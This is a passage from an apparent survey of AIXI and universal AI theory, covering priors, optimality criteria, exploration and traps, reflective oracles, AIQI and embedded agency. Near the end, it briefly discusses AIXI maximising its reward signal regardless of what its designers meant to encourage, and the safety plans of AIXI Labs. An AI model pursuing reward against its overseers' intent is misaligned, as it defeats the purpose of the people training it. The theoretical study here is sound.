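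The paper deals only with prediction, but the same calculation works for records of agents and their environments. Suppose that the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.99 and the ordinary machine U with 0.01, and that the weights of ν and ξ on the dogmatic machine are scaled to add up to one. A record in which some agent departs from π and comes to no harm is impossible in ν, so the dogmatic machine gives it 1/11 of the probability that U does. Four such records move the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the dogmatic machine to about 148 to 1 in favour of U.

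Records of agents that follow π have no effect, because both machines give them the same probability. An agent that starts out dogmatic and learns only from its own history produces only such records, so the records that could correct it have to come from agents that deviated from π.

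## Which optimality guarantees survive, and the agents built to recover them (since 2010)

On a badly chosen universal machine, AIXI can follow a poor policy indefinitely and still maximise expected reward under its own prior. This leaves open whether AIXI is optimal in any sense that doesn't depend on the machine. Researchers have tried several definitions of optimality, but none singled AIXI out, so they have designed other agents to meet the more useful definitions. Values are normalised as in the previous section, so a reward of 1 in every cycle has value 1.

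### Pareto optimality

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, including one that never does anything.

Suppose some rival policy beat a policy π in this sense. The two policies must differ, so there is a first history h that both could produce and after which they choose different actions. Take an environment that produces the percepts in h and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival receives less reward than π in this environment, so it doesn't beat π. The program for this environment only has to contain h and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not.

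In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, the policy "risky, safe" failed to be Pareto optimal only because the class had just two environments. It would become Pareto optimal if the class also had an environment where the risky action gives reward 1 in the first cycle and only the safe action gives reward in the second. Such environments need only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial for much smaller classes.

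### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν^π,

where V_ν^π is the value of π in environment ν at the start and w_ν is the universal prior's weight for ν. This sum is the value of π in the universal mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the test and the agent use the same universal machine. (Hutter's balanced Pareto optimality amounts to having this highest score.) The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward. Such an agent is as hard to build as AIXI, because replacing every reward r by 1 − r would turn one into the other.

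If the test uses a different universal machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Let a₁ be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which a₁ leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The mixture 0.999ν + 0.001ξ is universal. Under this mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

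Changing the agent's machine while keeping the test fixed can also give AIXI a dogmatic prior that brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for every computable policy there is a universal mixture under which its score is within ε of the maximum, so even a policy of doing nothing is rated almost maximally intelligent on some machine.

Legg and Joel Veness suggested in 2013 that the prior should be symmetric, so that a policy that acts at random scores 1/2. Checking that score alone would not reveal the rigged test above. With two actions, if random play scores 1/2 under ξ, it also scores 1/2 under the rigged mixture, because its first action leads to the good outcome half the time. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

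### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality concerns only the long run in each environment separately, so defining it requires no prior. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in each of them, the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value shrinks to zero as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far shrinks to zero.

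An agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky action that gives 0 up to cycle T and 1 in every later cycle. The agent does not know T, and in one further possible environment the risky action always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal even for this small class. Suppose the policy tries the risky action infinitely often in the environment where it never leads to a higher reward. Each try loses 0.05 in value, so the gap keeps returning to at least 0.05. Now suppose the policy stops after finitely many tries, and let T be the cycle of the last one. In the environment with that T, the policy receives the same percepts, so it also stops there and receives 1/2 forever when it could have had 1. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved more generally in 2011 that, for any tolerance below 1/4, no deterministic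 policy keeps the gap within that tolerance in the long run in all computable environments.

Strong asymptotic optimality is impossible only for deterministic policies, although *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* lists it simply as "impossible". In the example, an agent could try the risky action with probability 1/t in cycle t. It would then try the action infinitely often, but the gap these tries cause would be at most 1/(2t), because the value is an expectation over the agent's random choice. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter presented an agent for the general case in 2019, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*.

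A deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal here. It could try the risky action in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep taking it once it yields a reward. Each failure adds at most 1/2 to the sum of all gaps. The policy makes only 20 tries in the first million cycles, so the average gap over those cycles is about 0.00001.

Orseau's negative results of 2010 and 2013 show that AIXI does not meet even the weak definition.

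### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

In the same example, suppose a Bayesian agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the environment in which the risky action never succeeds, and divides the other half among all possible values of T. Let p be the agent's probability that the risky action would succeed now. A successful try raises its value by 1/2, because the agent can then repeat the action forever, and a failed try lowers it by 0.05. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least 1/11.

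Each failed try rules out the environments in which the action would have been rewarded, which hold at least 1/11 of the remaining weight. The environment in which the action is never rewarded keeps its weight of 1/2, so the total cannot fall below that. Seven failures can reduce the total to 0.51, but an eighth would take it below 1/2, so the agent stops trying the action after at most seven failures. If T is later than its last try, the agent gets only half the available reward forever, even though it gave the true environment a positive weight from the start.

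With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would accept up to 69 failures. A more patient agent explores longer, but any fixed discount factor limits how long. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to this limit. An agent that discounts has to start collecting reward early, when it still relies mostly on its prior. It then explores too little to ever correct the prior's biases.

Ergodic Markov decision processes, the class that resists dogmatic priors, are an exception here too. In these environments, the agent can always get back to every state. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent for this class is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without bound. The growing horizon eventually makes even an experiment that gives up a lot of reward worthwhile.

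### Agents with extra exploration

For more general environments, the remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only planned with its prior. Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI's policy. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment in AIXI's mixture, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

An agent using Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that this method is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the expected gap to the optimal value goes to zero. In the example above, suppose the true environment has a posterior weight of one in a million. After cycle T, the agent will draw it,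 or another environment in which the risky action is better, at least once in a million draws on average. The agent may take a very long time to discover the better action, but it keeps exploring.

These agents are not computable, and no computable agent could have the same guarantee. The diagonal argument against a computable AIXI also applies to policies that act partly at random, because an environment can reward whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take next. The policy then earns at most slightly more than 1/2 per cycle, while the optimal policy earns 1.

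### Traps

An asymptotically optimal agent can also behave in ways that nobody would want. Suppose an agent can earn 1/2 per cycle by leaving a red button alone. It assigns probability 0.999 to environments where the button destroys it, with no further reward, and 0.001 to environments where the button brings a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would never press it. A Thompson sampling agent presses it about once in a thousand draws. Leaving the button alone provides no evidence about it, so the probabilities stay the same, and if the button is deadly, the agent has a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 5,000 draws.

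Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best policy from its present situation onward, so it ignores how the agent got there. Once the agent has been destroyed, no policy can earn anything, so the optimal value is zero and the agent matches it. Leike and Hutter object that an agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal by entering a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are very low. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

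AIXI avoids traps if its prior identifies them, but a bad prior can stop it from exploring at all. Agents that explore regardless of the prior avoid that problem but fall into the traps. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good optimality criterion for general agents would be.

### The grain of truth problem

All the positive results so far require the true environment to have positive weight in the agent's prior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied Bayesian players in repeated games in 1993, called this condition a grain of truth. AIXI's prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, but not to environments that contain another AIXI.

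Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. Each shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins otherwise. The second player is part of the first player's environment. This environment never ends, so a program that could approximate its probabilities from below could also compute them, and with them the second player's moves. No program can compute AIXI, so the environment has no weight in the first player's mixture. Solomonoff's error bound therefore does not apply, and neither player is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

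It is hard to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, though small ones are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one such class consists of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed cycle and then defect, or defect earlier if another player has. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies does best to use one too. The class of all computable strategies lacks this property because the best response may not be computable. The class of all strategies has too many members for a prior to give each a positive weight.

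### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program, on a given input, produces a certain output with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

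This last rule prevents the usual contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule permits a random answer in that case.

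The oracle also handles programs that may never halt. If a program outputs α with probability 0.29, outputs β with probability 0.50 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle divides the remaining 0.21 between α and β in some way. Every such program then yields a proper probability distribution instead of a semimeasure.

An agent with access to the oracle can also handle ties between actions. To compare actions α and β, with values V(α) and V(β), it constructs a program that outputs α with probability ½(1 + V(α) − V(β)) and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal. A program with the oracle can therefore compute an optimal policy for any environment that such a program can compute, so the class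 of these programs contains best responses to its own members.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem in 2016. They also proved that some of these oracles are limit computable, although the original existence proof gave no way to construct one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) corrected and extended these results. In its main theorem, players use Thompson sampling over all environments that programs with the oracle can produce. In any computable game, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best response to the others then goes to one. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that there are other players. Their policies are limit computable if the oracle is.

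The theorem uses Thompson sampling because Bayes-optimal players might stop exploring an unknown game. If the players know the payoffs, see one another's moves and repeat the same game, they don't need the extra exploration. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in such games eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The 2016 article had suggested this without fully proving it. In matching pennies, players who care about little beyond the next round end up choosing each side about half the time. Bayesian players never need to randomise to be optimal, but here the two sides have equal value and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

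Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such ties are too fragile to rely on. If a small random real number is added to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. Within the class, the oracle can divide up missing probability in more than one way, which can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

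Their result has a more serious limitation. They acknowledge that it requires all players to use the same oracle, and that this is hard to justify for real agents. Limit computability also gives no error bound. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* nevertheless builds on reflective oracles for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 as a way to avoid AIXI's search through future actions. In addition to the mixture ξ over environments, the agent has a mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. After history h it takes the action

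arg maxₐ V_ξ^ζ(h, a),

where V_ξ^ζ(h, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes a now and afterwards acts as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every cycle up to the horizon, while this one has only the first.

Taking one maximum in each cycle can be enough because the agent learns from the result before taking the next, much as Bellman recommended improving a policy step by step. In the two-state example from the first section (where values were not scaled), an agent that expects to stay in A forever assigns a value of 10 to staying and 0.9 × 20 = 18 to moving to B, so it moves. But this requires the agent to estimate accurately what follows a move, and an agent that has always stayed has never seen what follows one.

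The 2023 proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal assumes, without justification, that the agent's own policy belongs to the class over which ζ averages and that the agent's estimates are sensible for actions it does not take. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that satisfies the first assumption, but they say nobody has shown that the second holds for any combination of policies and environments.

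### AIQI, an agent without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the second assumption by making the agent take random actions at a fixed rate. Self-AIXI with this change comes within a chosen ε of optimal in the long run. They also present AIQI, an agent that has no environment model and predicts only how much reward will follow each action.

The quantity it predicts is the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to one of M levels. With a discount factor of 0.5, H = 3 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, or 0.6 if there are ten levels. In each cycle AIQI then works as follows:

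1. For each action, it predicts the distribution of the return with a Bayesian mixture over many possible return-predictors, and computes the average.
2. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
3. It adds the action and the new percept to its history, and updates the weights of the return-predictors when a return they predicted becomes known.

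The agent learns an action's return only H − 1 cycles after it receives the action's reward. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and each mixture handles every N-th cycle. If H and N are both 3, the mixture that predicts in cycle 10 has already learned from the returns of cycles 1, 4 and 7. The return of cycle 7 depends on the rewards of cycles 7, 8 and 9, which have all arrived by then.

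Kim and Lee's main theorem is that, for every ε above zero, AIQI can be set up so that its value is within ε of the optimal value in the long run, with probability one. The theorem holds for every environment for which AIQI's mixtures contain a grain of truth. For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows exploration in at most one cycle in 1,000 and requires at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon H of 66 cycles and at least 104 separate mixtures.

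The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian mixture's predictions converge to the truth along the agent's own history. Because AIQI explores at a fixed rate, every short sequence of actions keeps some minimum probability, so the predictions must also become accurate for actions that AIQI rarely takes. AIQI therefore takes a nearly optimal action in almost every cycle, given how it will act later. A policy is optimal if no single change of action can improve it, and Kim and Lee show that it is nearly optimal if such changes can barely improve it. Lattimore and Hutter's negative theorem does not apply because AIQI acts partly at random.

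The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. With the settings above and two actions, the proof uses sequences of 39 actions, whose probability can be as low as about 10^(−129). The proof guarantees nothing until the predictor's error falls to about that size, although AIQI may do well much earlier.

The grain of truth is harder to guarantee for AIQI than for AIXI, even with no other agents. AIXI's mixture only has to contain the environment, but the returns AIQI predicts also depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictions. Its mixtures therefore have to contain a correct description of an agent that uses those same mixtures. A reflective oracle again provides a suitable class. If this class covers all computable environments, AIQI is incomputable, by the argument that applies to every agent with such a guarantee.

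With the same settings, AIQI's value in the mixture ξ also comes within ε of AIXI's in the long run, on the histories AIQI produces. Several AIQI agents in one game converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth about the others.

AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment divided into rounds. An agent that takes action 1 throughout a round receives a reward of 1 at the end. An agent that starts with action 1 but later takes a different action receives nothing, and one that starts with any other action receives a small reward, such as 0.2. Suppose that AIQI learns from the records of an agent that completes only a tenth of the rounds it begins with action 1. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 brings 0.1 on average and that the alternatives bring 0.2, so it avoids action 1. AIXI would learn to take action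 1 throughout, by Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies. It learns how the environment works and can plan better than the agent it watched.

The fixed exploration rate τ also leads AIQI into traps. If AIQI always has two actions to choose from and one would destroy it, then with τ = 0.001 it takes the destructive action at least once every 2,000 cycles on average.

Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with the context trees that Veness and colleagues used for MC-AIXI-CTW. They compared the two agents on three of the original games (biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid), with eight runs for each. MC-AIXI-CTW learned for 5,000 cycles in each game, fewer than Veness and colleagues had needed for near-optimal play. Kim and Lee gave it 200 simulations per action in the first two games and 40 in the grid, to save time.

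AIQI-CTW needs no simulations, so it chooses actions much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW, and it learned for 100,000 cycles in each game. Kim and Lee report that it did better in all three games given the same limited computing time, but acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The comparison is evidence that AIQI-CTW makes better use of limited computation, but it cannot show which agent learns more from the same experience. The experiments also don't test the theorem, because they used horizons of only 2 to 12 cycles and set N equal to H, whereas the proof requires a larger N.

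## Whether AIXI can guide practice as Bellman's equation did

The agents researchers have built from AIXI's theory play small games. Like AIXI, Bellman's equation began as a description of ideal planning, and reinforcement learning researchers later built practical methods on it. AIXI might similarly lead to practical methods for agents in unknown environments.

### The argument by precedent

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turned the equation into a learning method. The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, it receives a reward r, arrives in state s′ and makes the correction

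Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the step size α is a small number. The first two terms in the bracket are the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed next state in place of the average over all of them. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. In the two-state example from the first section, suppose the agent values moving from A to B at 10 and has already learned that B is worth 20. One move gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 10.8. In a finite table, the estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the step size suitably.

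Hutter hoped AIXI would play a similar role. In 2012 he called it "a gold standard for intelligent agents" that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. He compared his theory to superstring theory in physics because it would let researchers treat AI's many methods as approximations of a single ideal. In *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (2016), he claimed that the theory reduces all conceptual problems of AI to computational ones.

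The article *unbounded analysis* argues that anyone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem itself. Its example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe claimed to prove that no machine could play chess, because a player's next move does not follow of necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation, although no real computer could finish the search. He then proposed searching a smaller tree and judging the positions at its edge by rules such as counting pieces. It took 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, but Shannon, unlike Poe, already understood what a chess program had to do. The article calls AIXI a watershed for research on AI alignment because it was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing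 power. People could then state exactly how such an agent's goal differs from what its designers want.

The evidence since 2012 favours Bellman's equation over AIXI as a guide to practice. Hutter wrote that year that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could do it. By 2015 a different algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), had learned many Atari 2600 games by training a neural network with Watkins's correction.

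### Where the precedent fails

Shannon's search is computable. It would finish on a large enough computer, and an ordinary one can run it for tic-tac-toe. A student can run value iteration by hand on two states. AIXI has no such small case, because its mixture contains every program even when the environment has only one action and one percept.

Researchers have run planners with fewer hypotheses than AIXI. Hutter reports that a brute-force approximation of AIXI is feasible for repeated games in which two players have two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The results agreed with the theory, as far as such limited experiments can show. But Bellman and Kalaba had already described planners with a computable prior, so the success of such a planner is not evidence about the universal mixture.

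AIXI also lacks the error bounds available for Bellman's equation. Someone who stops value iteration early knows how far the table can be from the optimal values. Leike and Hutter's results rule out such a bound for AIXI on every universal machine, so an engineer who doubled the computing time of an approximation could not tell how much its error had shrunk.

AIXI and Bellman's equation differ less in the arbitrary choices they require. In a known Markov decision process, the probabilities and rewards are part of the problem, so only the discount factor has to be chosen, and AIXI requires that choice too. But when the environment is unknown, Bellman and Kalaba's planner depends on its prior just as AIXI does. Hutter's theory was supposed to remove the choice of prior, but a change of universal machine that adds only a few bits to a predictor's loss can give AIXI a dogmatic prior that keeps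 it on a poor policy forever.

### How Bellman methods lost their guarantees

An advocate of AIXI can reply that reinforcement learning gave up most of Bellman's guarantees and succeeded anyway. Large problems have too many states to store a value for each in a table, so programs estimate values with a function that has adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Correcting the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others, which can make learning diverge.

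van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State C leads to state D, and D leads back to itself until the process ends. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The program has a single weight w and estimates the value of C as w and that of D as 2w, so it would be exactly right with w = 0.

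Suppose that w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The program corrects its estimate for C by comparing its current estimate of 1 with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and raises w by 0.1 × 0.8 to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for D to 2.16 and the next target for C to 1.94. Each correction moves the target further away, and after 100 of them w is about 2,200.

Correcting D would reduce w, because D's target is only 0.9 times its own estimate. But at these settings, a correction to D lowers w by about half as much as a correction to C raises it, so for w to shrink, the program has to update D more than twice as often as C. It would do this if it learned from the states in the order the process visits them and the process stayed in D long enough. With a table, correcting C would leave D unchanged, and both estimates would shrink to zero.

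Leemon Baird had published a larger example in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star in which five outer states all lead to one inner state. The program updates all six states equally often, although the policy it is evaluating would soon reach the inner state. The program's weights grow without bound. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) points out that in a seven-state version, the weights could represent the correct values exactly.

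Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination behind these failures the deadly triad. It consists of function approximation, bootstrapping (correcting one estimate with another) and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another produced). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of these are safe together. This explains the success of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned about the policy it was playing. The rule may be too simple, since *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions an example of on-policy training that diverged.

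DQN combines all three and still learned to play. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of it on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61 percent of the runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates often rose above a million but usually came back down, and they never grew without bound. Computing the targets with a separate copy of the network, updated only occasionally, made estimates above 100 less common.

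Small cases with computable answers helped researchers deal with these failures. Researchers knew that the right answer in Baird's example was zero, so they could see that the method was at fault, and many later papers used the example to test new algorithms. Baird proposed a method that is sure to converge, though not necessarily to the same values. If an approximation of AIXI behaved oddly, researchers could not check it against the right answer in the same way.

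But small cases don't fully explain the success of DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that larger networks were less stable, though they had expected the opposite because a flexible enough network could treat each state separately, as a table does. The clearest evidence that DQN worked was its score in the games, and an approximation of AIXI could be judged by its scores too.

Bellman's equation also had the advantage of supplying a correction that a program can compute from a single step of experience. AIXI's definition supplies no such correction for choosing actions. AIXI's predictor does have an equivalent, because a network that trains on the output of random programs computes a correction after every batch of symbols. Bellman's equation is therefore a better precedent for AIXI's predictor than for the whole agent.

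### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

Kolmogorov complexity also falls short of Bellman's equation in all three respects. No program computes it, no algorithm can bound the error of an approximation in general, and its value depends on the choice of universal machine. It nevertheless inspired minimum description length, a statistical method that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. To choose between models, a statistician adds the number of bits needed to describe each model to the number needed to describe the data with that model's help, then picks the model with the smallest total. These lengths are computable because the statistician chooses the set of codes in advance.

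A string of 1,000 bits that contains 900 ones takes 1,000 bits to write out. A second code first gives the number of ones, which takes about 10 bits, and then specifies which of the strings with that many ones it is, which takes about 464. The total is about 474 bits, so the method selects the second code. For the alternating string 0101…, the second code needs about 1,005 bits, so the method would write the string out, although a very short program could print it. To detect the pattern, the statistician would have had to include a code for alternation. MC-AIXI-CTW has a similar limitation because it replaces all programs with context trees.

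Hutter has also tried to make practical use of Kolmogorov complexity. In 2006 he started the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, in which people compete to compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia, because he thinks compressing well is closely related to predicting well and so to acting intelligently. Nobody knows how much longer the best entry is than the shortest possible one. But the length of any entry that reproduces the text is an upper limit on the shortest possible length, so the shorter of two entries is closer to it.

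AIXI offers no such comparison between agents. The ideal measure is the Legg-Hutter score, on which AIXI ranks highest. The better of two agents would be closer to AIXI on this scale, but nobody can compute either agent's score. A program can approach a computable policy's score from below, but at any moment the policy with the higher estimate may have the lower true score. Minimum description length is useful even though its ideal is incomputable, because people can measure whether they are getting closer to it, which they cannot do for AIXI as a whole.

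The ideal may not have been necessary, because Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a closely related method in 1968, apparently without starting from Kolmogorov complexity.

### An agent outside its environment

A different objection is that AIXI is the wrong ideal for an agent in the physical world, even if it could be approximated well. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so events can alter or destroy her, and the world may contain copies of her.

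Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. They use AIXI partly as a foil and partly as a standard to meet, because they want to understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei.

One of their examples shows how hard it is for an agent to reason about its own choice. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it chooses by looking for proofs about what each action would bring. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in formal logic a conditional with a false premise counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P has a proof. An agent that looks for this proof first and searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

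AIXI avoids this trap because its hypotheses treat its actions as outside inputs that they do not have to explain. For the same reason, it cannot represent the computer it runs on as the source of those actions. *unbounded analysis* adds that, even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to completely specify an agent that can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, noted that people usually assumed embeddedness failures without proving them. They studied joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, so its hypotheses must explain both. In their simplest environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. AIXI's own mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, but joint AIXI's predictor may not. For some action sequences,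 the probability it gives to the correct reward repeatedly falls a fixed distance below 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards goes to zero.

The result changes if one rescales the predictor at every symbol, as Solomonoff wanted. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictor learns every deterministic computable environment that goes on forever, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Together, the two theorems show that the original predictor learns to give the wrong reward little probability but may still give some probability to the sequence ending. Suppose it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01. The remaining 0.39 belongs to programs that print nothing further. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98.

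It is unclear how much this matters for joint AIXI's behaviour, because its policy may never produce the bad action sequences. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because they have no useful guarantee about what the policy does. They doubt that rescaling is enough in random environments but leave the question open. Their results support neither the common assumption that joint AIXI fails in practice nor the hope that a small change to AIXI's predictor would make it a good embedded agent.

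*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives its agents a prior over whole universes, each of which contains the agent's own policy as well as the environment. With a reflective oracle, this prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns positive probability to the actual universe, so the agents can learn to predict one another.

An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 5/7. In classical game theory, a player's choice has no bearing on the other's, so defecting is always better. The universal prior tends to raise p, because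 a universe with two similar players has a shorter description than one with two different players. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to count one's own choice as evidence in this way, and the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute.

Genewein and colleagues write that this framework has addressed AIXI's inability to see itself as part of the environment and to consider other agents like itself. Their claim holds for self-prediction, but less so for Emmy's other difficulties. The agent still has unlimited computing power and an incomputable oracle, so it is not smaller than its world. Wyeth and Hutter say that nobody knows how an earlier agent built on reflective oracles would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent rewrites its own program to become more capable.

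### Wyeth's programme and AIXI Labs

Cole Wyeth draws a more optimistic conclusion from the embeddedness objections. His series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes universal AI as a central paradigm for agent foundations, the study of what ideal agents are and how they reason. He wants researchers to state AIXI's supposed limitations as theorems, and he expects that many can be fixed within the theory or do not arise in practice. His work on joint AIXI shows the merit of this approach by replacing a vague claim of failure with a specific one about missing probability.

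AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped to found and that was announced in July 2026, applies the theory to AI systems. It holds that agents which keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It admits that this claim needs more rigour and that it is unsure how closely, or by what route, such agents would converge. It plans to study risks and safeguards for variants of AIXI, then test the results on agents built from language models. It prefers AIXI to textbook reinforcement learning because textbook theory often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the traps that matter most for safety.

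A critic who replied to the announcement objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI maximises the rewards in its history regardless of what the people who gave them meant to encourage, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. The critic argued that developers have settled on training models first on text, and then by reinforcement learning in limited episodes with a fairly secure source of reward, because this keeps the signal effective. If so, a better theoretical model would be an assistance game, in which an agent has to find out what a person wants and help them achieve it.

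The objection is convincing about current training. It does not refute a claim about future agents with much longer horizons, but it gives a reason developers may not build them, since a longer horizon would help developers only if the reward still conveyed what they wanted. Neither side has produced a theorem or experiment that settles the matter.

Convergence towards "some version of AIXI" also rules out very little unless AIXI Labs restricts the prior, because a suitable universal prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy at first. Restricting the prior requires a standard for which priors are acceptable, which nobody has settled for AIXI itself.

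Genewein and colleagues use AIXI more modestly, as the theoretical limit of a scale of intelligence. The scale starts with a system about as capable as a median person and passes through one that outperforms large groups of experts. They use the Legg-Hutter score to give some formal meaning to the idea that intelligence can keep increasing, and say they do not use it literally. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare a trained language model with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

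They liken the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is too generous to AIXI, because thermodynamics gives engineers a number to measure an engine against. For example, no engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 can convert more than 62.5 percent of that heat into work. AIXI sets a limit too, but nobody can calculate how far a given system is from it.

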